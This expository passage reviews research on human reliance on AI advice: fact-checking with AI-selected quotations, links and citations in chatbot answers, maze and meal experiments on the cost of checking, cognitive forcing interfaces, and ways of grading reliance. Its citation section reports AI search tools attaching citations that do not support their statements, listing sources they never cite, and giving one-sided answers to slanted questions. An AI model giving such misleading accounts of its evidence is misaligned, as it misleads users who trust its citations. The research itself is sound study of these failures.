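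A set of passages can also be incomplete. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. One participant, asked to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, found only a couple of tours in the paragraphs and nothing about eleven, but answered that the claim was true. The paragraphs didn't give the number of tours, so they could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

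None of the groups outperformed ChatGPT. If we weight the figures in the table by ChatGPT's accuracy, the group with both kinds of help was right on about 77% of claims, just below ChatGPT's 78%. Out of every 100 claims, the group with only the paragraphs was right on about 12 of the 22 that ChatGPT got wrong, but wrong on about 16 of the 78 that ChatGPT got right.

### Separating the evidence from the verdict

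Jain and colleagues broke an AI's output into parts to find out which ones helped participants judge whether single sentences were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels, with three people rating each sentence.

The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations from web pages, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

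Across all the sentences, the AI was 87.7% accurate and participants working alone were 75.1% accurate. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was only 60.5% accurate on these, so people had more to contribute.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged these and some other sentences. All could do their own research online. One group had no help from the AI, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table compares three groups on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

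| Shown with the sentence | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The quotations made people more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy further on the sentences the AI got right but greatly lowered it on those it got wrong. Of the forms of help, only the search results with selected quotations produced a statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy.

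Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, with an overall accuracy of 68.7%. The AI's selection of relevant passages therefore seems to have helped, even though the conclusions it drew from them were often wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that some of the evidence may have been sound even when the AI reached the wrong verdict. A person who saw only the evidence could then draw the right conclusion.

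Participants also relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without reasons. Those who saw the verdict alone did somewhat worse than unaided people on the cases the AI got wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, found that wrong labels from a language model misled online workers judging whether statements were true. The workers were less confident when relying on the model led them to make mistakes, so they may have sensed that the advice was doubtful.

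Seeing two opposing outputs did not cause over-reliance, but people who saw them were 64.9% accurate, slightly below those with no help. The group shown both outputs had far more text to read than any other group, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

In a later round, when many participants had practised the task, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, perhaps because practised participants already knew how to find the evidence. Unaided people were 74.1% accurate on the 280 sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

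### Combining human and AI judgments by confidence

Jain and colleagues also tested splitting the sentences between the AI and people, using the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote of several people for the other 280.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with unaided people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
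| The AI, with people judging those sentences from its quotations | 91.3% |

Both combinations achieved complementary performance, which required dividing the work. When people judged all the sentences themselves, the AI's help improved their accuracy, but they did not outperform the AI, which was right on about 92% of the sentences where its confidence was above 62%.

The gain from dividing the work is better established than the further gain from the quotations. People who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the group that saw the quotations, so practice may explain some of its advantage. In the later round, where the unaided participants were also more practised, combined accuracy was 90.3% without the quotations and 90.5% with them. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gains may be smaller on new sentences.

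The method needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It also differs from an ordinary AI-advised decision, because people have no say in most of the sentences.

### Links in answers from chatbots

The participants in Jain and colleagues' study could read the quotations without leaving the page, but chatbots often provide links instead. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues studied how people use these links.

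In the first study, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, describing their thoughts as they worked. They could not do their own web searches. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants agreed with it in all but one of these. It was wrong in 13 attempts, and participants still agreed with it in nine of them.

Participants then tried the questions again with suggestions for follow-up requests, such as asking for sources. Over the two rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked a source in seven of those cases. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. A participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake after reading the sources. Of the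 30 times that participants checked a source, they still accepted a wrong answer four times.

In a follow-up experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Theta answered half of each participant's questions correctly. Its answers could come with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers checked that the links were real and relevant, and found the pages generally accurate.

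| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the questions had surprising answers. The links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while the explanations made them accept more of both.

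With links alone, people answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for Theta and less than 50% for people in the pilot study. This would count as complementary performance, but the small lead over Theta could be due to chance. The researchers had also set Theta's accuracy far below that of a typical chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about whether links would help people outperform a better AI.

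### Opening the links

Kim and colleagues report that most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for every question that had them. Overall, participants opened a link in 26% of the cases where they could. In the smaller study, where a researcher was watching, the figure was 64%.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. Those who opened links spent about twice as long on a question. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with, and the links may not account for the whole difference.

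Links can affect how people see an answer even when they aren't opened. Some participants said the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and they also thought Theta's answer was better justified.

This higher confidence did not make people more likely to accept wrong answers in the experiment. When Theta was wrong, participants who didn't open the links answered correctly slightly more often than participants who had no links. But all the links led to relevant pages, so the experiment could not show what happens when people trust links to pages that don't support the answer.

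### Contradictions within an explanation

An explanation without sources can still expose a wrong answer if it contradicts that answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share just under half. A reader could reject the response without knowing whether either figure was correct.

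Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally in text from ChatGPT, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. Most people still accepted the answer even though these contradictions were fairly easy to spot.

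Looking for contradictions is a one-sided check, since a consistent explanation can be entirely false.

### Citations that do not support the answer

The links in these experiments were better than many people encounter in practice. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public AI search tools and "deep research" systems, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. They split each answer into statements and used the language model GPT-5 to judge whether each source supported each statement.

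The table gives their results for six of the systems as of August 2025. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to.

| System | Citation accuracy | Listed sources never cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 0% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 32.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 57.5% |
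| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 51.7% |

These figures are estimates. GPT-5's judgments correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human checkers, and the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in one place and 50.3% in another. Another problem is that systems list sources they never cite, which makes an answer look well researched without showing the reader what those sources are supposed to support.

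Other tests have produced higher figures for some systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one set of 100 research tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research system to 94% for Claude with web search. On another set of 100 tasks, taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and scoring methods, so they do not establish a single error rate. The paper also notes that such tests don't check whether the cited web addresses exist.

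People who opened links as rarely as Kim and colleagues' participants did would probably miss most of these errors. Suppose an answer has 100 citations and 79 are accurate, as with GPT-5 deep research. A reader who opened 26 of the links at random and recognised every mismatch would find only five or six of the 21 bad citations.

### Missing citations

Sometimes a system has good evidence but doesn't show it to the reader. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines deep research systems in which several AI agents pass information to one another. It distinguishes statements that the agent's material doesn't fully support from supported statements that lack the necessary citations. For instance, a citation can disappear when one agent uses another's work. In two of the three systems, unsupported statements were the main problem early in the process, but citation errors became more common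 later.

An unsupported statement deserves suspicion, but a supported statement that lacks a citation may be sound. The reader can't tell which kind of error they are looking at without searching for the evidence themselves.

Similar problems occur in everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It found that search results supported most of the responses, but some claims relied on results the AI had not cited. Claims without support in the search results, which probably came from the model's training, were often inaccurate.

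Whether people receive any sources also depends on the system. When Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. An automated judge gave three of the models higher average scores for factual accuracy when they could search than when they could not, but gave Claude a slightly lower one.

### Selective evidence and unreliable sources

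A set of citations can mislead even if each one is accurate. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked deep research systems 168 questions on matters of public debate, worded to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided if it did not include points for both sides. The systems gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of these questions. In one example, GPT-5 deep research gave a one-sided answer to each of two opposite versions of the same question.

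A reader who checked every citation in such an answer could confirm each point and still get the wrong impression of the evidence as a whole. The highlighted opening of the film review was misleading in the same way, but a reader can finish a review in a few minutes, whereas they can't read everything the AI might have found on energy policy.

The sources can also be wrong. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite research in which language models replaced correct knowledge with incorrect retrieved text more than 60% of the time. If an AI copies an error from a web page and cites that page, the citation is accurate, but a reader who trusts the page will find support for the wrong answer.

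Consulting several sources helps only if they don't share the same errors. Amani and colleagues found that each chatbot's search engine favoured particular websites and that the models preferred to cite popular pages. Three cited pages that agree may therefore be weaker confirmation than they appear, particularly if they copied the claim from one another.

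## The cost of checking and the choice to check

People who can verify an AI's answer may still choose not to. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, although the linked pages were real and relevant. Whether evidence improves a team's decisions therefore depends partly on how much work it takes to use and what people gain by using it.

### Solving, checking or accepting

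Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance often results from a choice. A person can solve the case alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Solving and checking take time and mental effort, while accepting takes almost none but carries the risk that the AI is wrong. People tend to choose the option that seems most worth the effort, though they may not weigh the options consciously. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy compared with solving the case, and easy enough to be worth doing.

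Vasconcelos and colleagues don't give a formula, but we can write a simple one. Let *V* be the value of a right answer to the person, *a* the AI's accuracy, *h* the person's accuracy alone and *k* their accuracy if they check the AI's answer and solve the case when the check fails. Let *c*ₛ be the cost of solving and *c*ₖ the average cost of checking, including any solving that follows. The expected returns are

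Accepting: *aV*

Checking: *kV* − *c*ₖ

Solving: *hV* − *c*ₛ.

Checking beats accepting if (*k* − *a*)*V* is greater than *c*ₖ. It beats solving if (*k* − *h*)*V* is greater than *c*ₖ − *c*ₛ.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a worker who checks its answers is right 95% of the time, and each right answer earns 50 cents. Checking then earns an average of 7.5 cents more per answer than accepting. A worker who values their time at 20 cents a minute should check only if it takes less than about 23 seconds. If a right answer earns one cent, the limit falls to under half a second. Checking also adds less when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time and checking raises this to 99%, the worker should spend no more than six seconds checking each answer, even at 50 cents per right answer. Accepting answers unchecked can therefore be sensible for the worker even when it makes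 the team less accurate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains why many experiments found no benefit from explanations. They suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study may have been so easy to judge that an explanation saved no effort, while the arguments about LSAT questions may have been too hard to follow. In daily life, people do catch AI mistakes when they are obvious or the outcome matters. For example, people correct a virtual assistant that misunderstands a request, and they rarely send a suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

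### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with a total of 731 online workers. Participants had to find the correct exit from each maze among four possible ones, so someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong recommendation a quarter of the time. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. In a pretest, six people tried the mazes without help, and the researchers kept only the small mazes that all six solved and the larger ones that at least one person got wrong.

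The AI was simulated and gave the right exit for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. Participants first practised with feedback on whether each answer was right, then did the main set without it. Those assigned to easy and medium mazes did 30, of which the AI got six wrong. Those assigned to hard mazes did 15.

Some participants saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or listed beside it as steps such as "left, up, right". The path was valid whenever the AI was right and went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. A careful check could therefore always show whether the AI was right, whereas in an ordinary maze a broken path doesn't prove the exit wrong.

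The paper reports the differences in over-reliance as estimates from a statistical model. It doesn't state their scale, but they cannot be percentage points because one interval extends beyond 150. The table treats them as differences in log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, and converts them to odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were twice as high in the condition named first.

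| Mazes | Conditions compared | Ratio of odds | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Recommendation only and highlighted path | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | Recommendation only and highlighted path | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | Recommendation only and highlighted path | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium | Written directions and highlighted path | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Hard | Written directions and highlighted path | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
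| Hard | Bonus of 1 cent and bonus of 50 cents | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

In Study 1, with 340 participants, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. If someone who sees only the recommendation accepts half of the AI's wrong answers on hard mazes, an odds ratio of 5.7 means they would accept about 15% if they also saw the highlighted path.

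The results for easier mazes are uncertain. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlights would make no difference on easy mazes and count this prediction as confirmed, but the interval allows for a large effect in either direction. They also predicted that highlights would help on medium mazes. The estimate is in that direction, and its interval overlaps heavily with the one for hard mazes, so the study doesn't show that the benefit begins only when mazes are hard.

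Highlights also made people more accurate on hard mazes, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. It compared people who saw the highlights with people who saw only the recommendation, so it doesn't show that the teams outperformed both the AI and people working alone.

### The same path in two forms

Study 2 compared 170 new participants, who saw written directions, with the 170 from Study 1 who had seen highlights. The directions described the same path but took more effort to follow, because people had to trace each step on the maze. On both medium and hard mazes, people over-relied on the AI more with the directions than with the highlights. In an exploratory analysis, people with written directions relied on wrong answers about as much as people with no explanation.

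This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters in its own right, because both forms contained everything needed to verify the answer. But the researchers recorded only which exit people chose. Some participants may have ignored the directions, and others may have tried to follow them and lost their place. Shorter, clearer evidence would help both groups, but paying people to try harder might not help those who lose their place.

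Study 3 used hard mazes to test whether over-reliance would disappear if errors were obvious. The highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall for 16 people, and continued beyond the wall in blue for another 15. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer, but the group was small and each person saw only three wrong answers, so the true rate may be somewhat above zero.

The blue path also reduced the need to check, because it appeared only when the AI was wrong. Anyone who had noticed this during practice could reject the answer without examining the maze. A real system that could detect that its path crossed a wall could look for another path instead. The study shows that people will reject an answer they can easily see is wrong, but it doesn't show that a real AI could make its errors this visible.

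### Paying people to be right

In Study 4, 114 people worked on hard mazes. The bonus for each correct answer was one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Highlighted paths again reduced over-reliance.

Participants experienced both bonuses, so the contrast may have made the larger one more motivating than it would have been on its own. The amounts were also unusual. At 50 cents a maze, eight right answers would have doubled the $4 or so that participants in the other maze studies earned for a 20-minute session.

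Study 5 measured how much money people would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The lower amount changed after each choice to find the point at which the person valued both options equally. If someone was indifferent between 100 credits without the explanation and 70 with it, the explanation was worth 30 credits to them.

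People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% credible interval 5 to 29). On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for highlights than for written directions (10 to 28). A hundred credits were worth ten cents on medium mazes, so 19 credits were worth slightly less than two cents.

These amounts are rough, so the ranking of the explanations is more informative than the exact prices. The formula printed in the paper would give someone who took the explanation at 50 credits and again at 25 a next offer of 37.5, when the offer should have gone lower.

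People also valued highlights more for medium mazes than for easy ones, even though Study 1 found no clear reduction in over-reliance on medium mazes. They may value an explanation because it makes the work easier, whether or not it helps them catch more errors.

### How far the maze results extend

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two similar ones in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. Participants read one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers stopped both early because they saw no large effect.

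They suspect that even the hard version was too easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for the relevant words. In the hard version, at least 7 of the 17 people without explanations in one study, and 17 of the 57 in the other, said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. They gave a similar reason for the lack of a clear effect on medium mazes. If every failure can be put down to an easy task, the account is hard to refute. A stronger test would be to measure the effort of solving and checking beforehand, then predict which explanations will work.

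Reading a passage to check an answer is also closer to ordinary uses of AI than tracing a path through a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal, the stakes were low and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few explanation techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task by hand, and suggests building more.

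### Interfaces that make people stop and think

A different account of over-reliance is that people rarely think through individual recommendations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. They argue that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is and follow its advice accordingly. An explanation from the AI may then strengthen that impression even if nobody examines its content.

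Some evidence supports this view. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which uninformative explanations raised people's trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. But people who saw the written maze directions, which were tedious to check, accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the recommendation.

If people don't think analytically by default, a designer could add a step that prompts them to. Buçinca and colleagues call such steps cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. The researchers tested three versions:

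- People had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- People gave their own answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates, choosing both from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of its suggested replacements. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without the AI's confidence, and others had no AI.

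| Condition | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable | 17% |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% | 35% |
| Suggestion and explanation with a forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% | 33% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance on the AI when choosing an ingredient from 64% to 48%, but did not improve overall performance. Judging by the figures in the table, this was because their gains and losses almost cancelled out. On the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, the forcing steps raised the rate at which people chose the right ingredient by 19 percentage points. On the other three quarters, they lowered it to 67%, from about 72% when people saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

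Neither group came close to the AI's 75% accuracy. The forcing steps made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but people still rejected too many right ones to benefit from the AI's much higher accuracy. When the AI was wrong, they also did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion.

### What forcing people to think costs

Waiting 30 seconds for each suggestion adds 50 minutes to every 100 cases. People also rated the interfaces with forcing steps as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The direct comparisons only partly support this, because ratings of trust, preference and mental demand did not differ significantly between the two kinds of interface. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly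 correlational, in that people who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

Forcing steps may help people more if they have a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of people who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among those with a high need for cognition. The rise among those with a low need for cognition, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group.

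*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that future violence, like reoffending, cannot be verified when the decision is made, so extra thought may not lead people to conclusive evidence.

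The cost-benefit account may also explain the successes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a forcing step makes blind acceptance take more time or effort. For example, someone who must wait 30 seconds anyway can spend the time forming their own answer. The meal experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the idea that the delay interrupts intuitive thinking, since both predict fewer unexamined answers. The maze results favour the cost-benefit account somewhat, because people responded to a larger bonus and to clearer evidence without any forcing step. Both accounts could be partly right. People may follow habit by default, with effort and reward affecting how often they depart from it.

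### Showing only part of an explanation

A designer can also encourage people to think by leaving part of an explanation for them to work out. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network with links of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

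In both studies, people with partial explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, but full explanations worked better. These results support Fok and Weld's conjecture that an incomplete explanation can still make checking easier, but they give no reason to prefer a partial explanation when a full one is available. Any benefit from making people think harder was evidently smaller than the benefit of the missing information.

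People with a high need for cognition again gained more from explanations. Task difficulty also mattered. De Jong (2026) writes in a workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI. He considers this consistent with the cost-benefit account.

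This complicates the advice to reserve explanations for hard tasks. A highlighted path is more useful in a hard maze because following it still takes little skill. But if the person must complete the explanation, a harder task also makes checking harder, and they may give up and accept the answer. Harder tasks encourage checking only if the effort of checking rises less than the effort of solving the task.

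### Time pressure

A deadline leaves less time for checking, so we would expect people to rely on the AI more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports this effect in computational pathology, where software helps to analyse tissue samples. The average weight that 28 participants gave the AI's advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017). On the usual scale for this measure, 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. People who were more confident in their own judgment gave the advice slightly less weight. These figures measure overall reliance on the AI's advice, so they don't show how many more wrong answers people accepted.

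People who use generative AI at work report something similar. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2025 study by Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at Microsoft Research, in which users assessed their own thinking when they worked with AI. Time pressure and a lack of knowledge about the subject were associated with greater reliance on AI. Such self-reports can show when people feel they are checking less, but not whether they accept more errors.

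In some jobs, people may have no time to examine individual explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they could not spend time on explanations of predictions for individual patients. They asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Relying on a track record that someone else has checked once takes far less effort than verifying each answer.

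### Stakes and repeated use

Higher stakes should make people check more, and the results from the maze bonuses support this. But a bonus for solving a puzzle is a limited substitute for the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to high-stakes decisions, partly because people weigh losses differently from gains. The person who checks may also not be the one who suffers if the answer is wrong. A worker on a fixed wage with a quota to meet has little personal reason to spend five more minutes on a case, even if an error would be expensive for the customer.

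De Jong also says that many organisations adopt AI to work faster, which conflicts with adding steps that slow people down. If a competing product offers the same advice without the delay, organisations will be under pressure to switch. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, tells Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as healthcare may accept such delays, but users of consumer products usually abandon systems that require mental effort.

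Repetition could also weaken any benefit. De Jong expects people who see the same prompt many times to learn to respond without thinking, as they do with frequent security warnings. He argues by analogy, and notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions measures effects within a single session. The maze studies could not test this prediction either, because Vasconcelos and colleagues kept sessions short to avoid fatigue.

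Using a language model may also give people less reason to check, because they feel surer of their answers. De Jong cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which access to a language model improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their accuracy. Most participants entered a single prompt, with no follow-up questions. In the cost-benefit account, the decision to check depends on how much people expect to gain from it, and someone who believes the answer is almost certainly right will expect to gain very little.

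Designers can make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites work on data analysis in which users were better at verifying and correcting a system's output when it divided the task into separate goals and assumptions they could edit. Someone who doubts a final figure can then examine one assumption, such as which customers the analysis excluded, without redoing the whole analysis.

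## Relying well on advice that cannot be checked

A loan officer cannot confirm beforehand that an applicant will repay, nor can a judge confirm that a defendant won't reoffend. They still have to decide, and an AI's prediction may be among the best information they have. Since they can't check the prediction, they have to judge whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

### Two ways to grade reliance

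Researchers often call a person's reliance on an AI "appropriate" without making clear what they mean. Fok and Weld distinguish two meanings. Reliance is appropriate in the outcome-graded sense if the person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. It is appropriate in the strategy-graded sense if the person accepts the answer when they could expect the AI to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. Most experiments measure over-reliance and under-reliance in the outcome-graded sense.

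Suppose the loan officer accepts the AI's prediction that the two borrowers with identical applications will repay, and one of them defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, the officer relied appropriately on the AI for the borrower who repaid and over-relied on it for the one who defaulted. Under the strategy-graded definition, the officer relied on it appropriately both times if 90% of such applicants repay and the officer had no better information.

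Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 cases, we would expect the AI to make one mistake. Someone who always accepts its answers would over-rely on it once by the outcome-graded definition, but has no sensible way to avoid this. If they used their own judgment on 1,000 of the cases, they would make about 400 mistakes and have only a 1% chance of including the case the AI got wrong.

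The outcome-graded definition also leaves out what a person does after rejecting an answer, so someone who replaces the AI's wrong answer with a different wrong answer still counts as relying on it appropriately. Avery and Blake, the two image labellers who could tell perfectly when their AI was right, both have near-perfect reliance by this definition, yet Avery's team is 82% accurate and Blake's is 55%.

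Fok and Weld recommend either using the strategy-graded definition or dropping the term and measuring the team's performance instead. That performance depends on outcome-graded rates and on how often the person finds the right answer after rejecting the AI's. The rates become misleading when researchers treat every accepted error as a lapse of judgment. A good strategy doesn't guarantee good results, because the team's performance may fall if people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI.

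### What a person can know without checking

The simplest guide to whether to accept advice that can't be checked is the AI's overall track record, but it can't help the team outperform both members. The track record is the same for every case, so it gives the person no reason to accept one answer and reject another. The best they can do is always use the more accurate member's answers, and the team then scores exactly as well as that member.

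The features of a case can help a person decide when to rely on advice they cannot check. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail in snowy landscapes, where experienced photographers often override it. Suppose one shot in ten is in snow, and the camera gets 95% of ordinary shots right but only 20% of those in snow, while the photographer gets 85% of either kind right. The camera alone is right 87.5% of the time and the photographer alone 85%. A photographer who takes over only in snow is right 94% of the time, without needing to know which of the settings they override were correct.

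The type of recommendation can also indicate how reliable it is, because some AI systems make one kind of error much more often than another. Suppose an AI predicts that 40 of 100 borrowers will default and 60 will repay, and is right about 38 of the first group but only 42 of the second. A loan officer working alone would be right about 80% of each group, so the AI and the officer would each get 80 cases right. If the officer accepts every prediction of default and judges the other 60 cases alone, the team gets 86 right.

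An AI can also state how confident it is in each answer. If its confidence is calibrated, it is right in 70% of the cases where it is 70% confident, though the person can't tell which ones. Calibrated confidence helps only if it varies between cases, as it did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues. An AI that is right 80% of the time and always gives its confidence as 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence adds nothing to what the person could learn from its track record.

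Finally, the person may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the AI lacks. If those facts are independent of the AI's evidence once we know the true outcome, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = AI's odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how common such a fact is when the prediction is right, divided by how common it is when the prediction is wrong. Suppose an AI gives a borrower a 90% chance of repaying, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the loan officer learns that the borrower's employer is about to close. If this is three times as common among people who default, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the officer should still expect repayment. If it is 18 times as common, they fall to 1 to 2, and the officer should expect default. Private information can therefore justify overriding the AI, but only if it is strong enough to outweigh the AI's evidence.

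For a human-AI team to outperform both members, the person must accept the AI's right answers more often than its wrong ones. All of these sources except the overall track record make this possible, though none of them verifies an individual answer.

### The right rate and the right cases

A person may follow an AI too often or too rarely, or follow it at the right rate but on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these problems by comparing four scores:

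- The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always following whichever member is more accurate.
- The rational benchmark, *R*, is the best expected score for an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's in each case, using all the information available.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the best expected score for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.
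- *B* is the real person's score.

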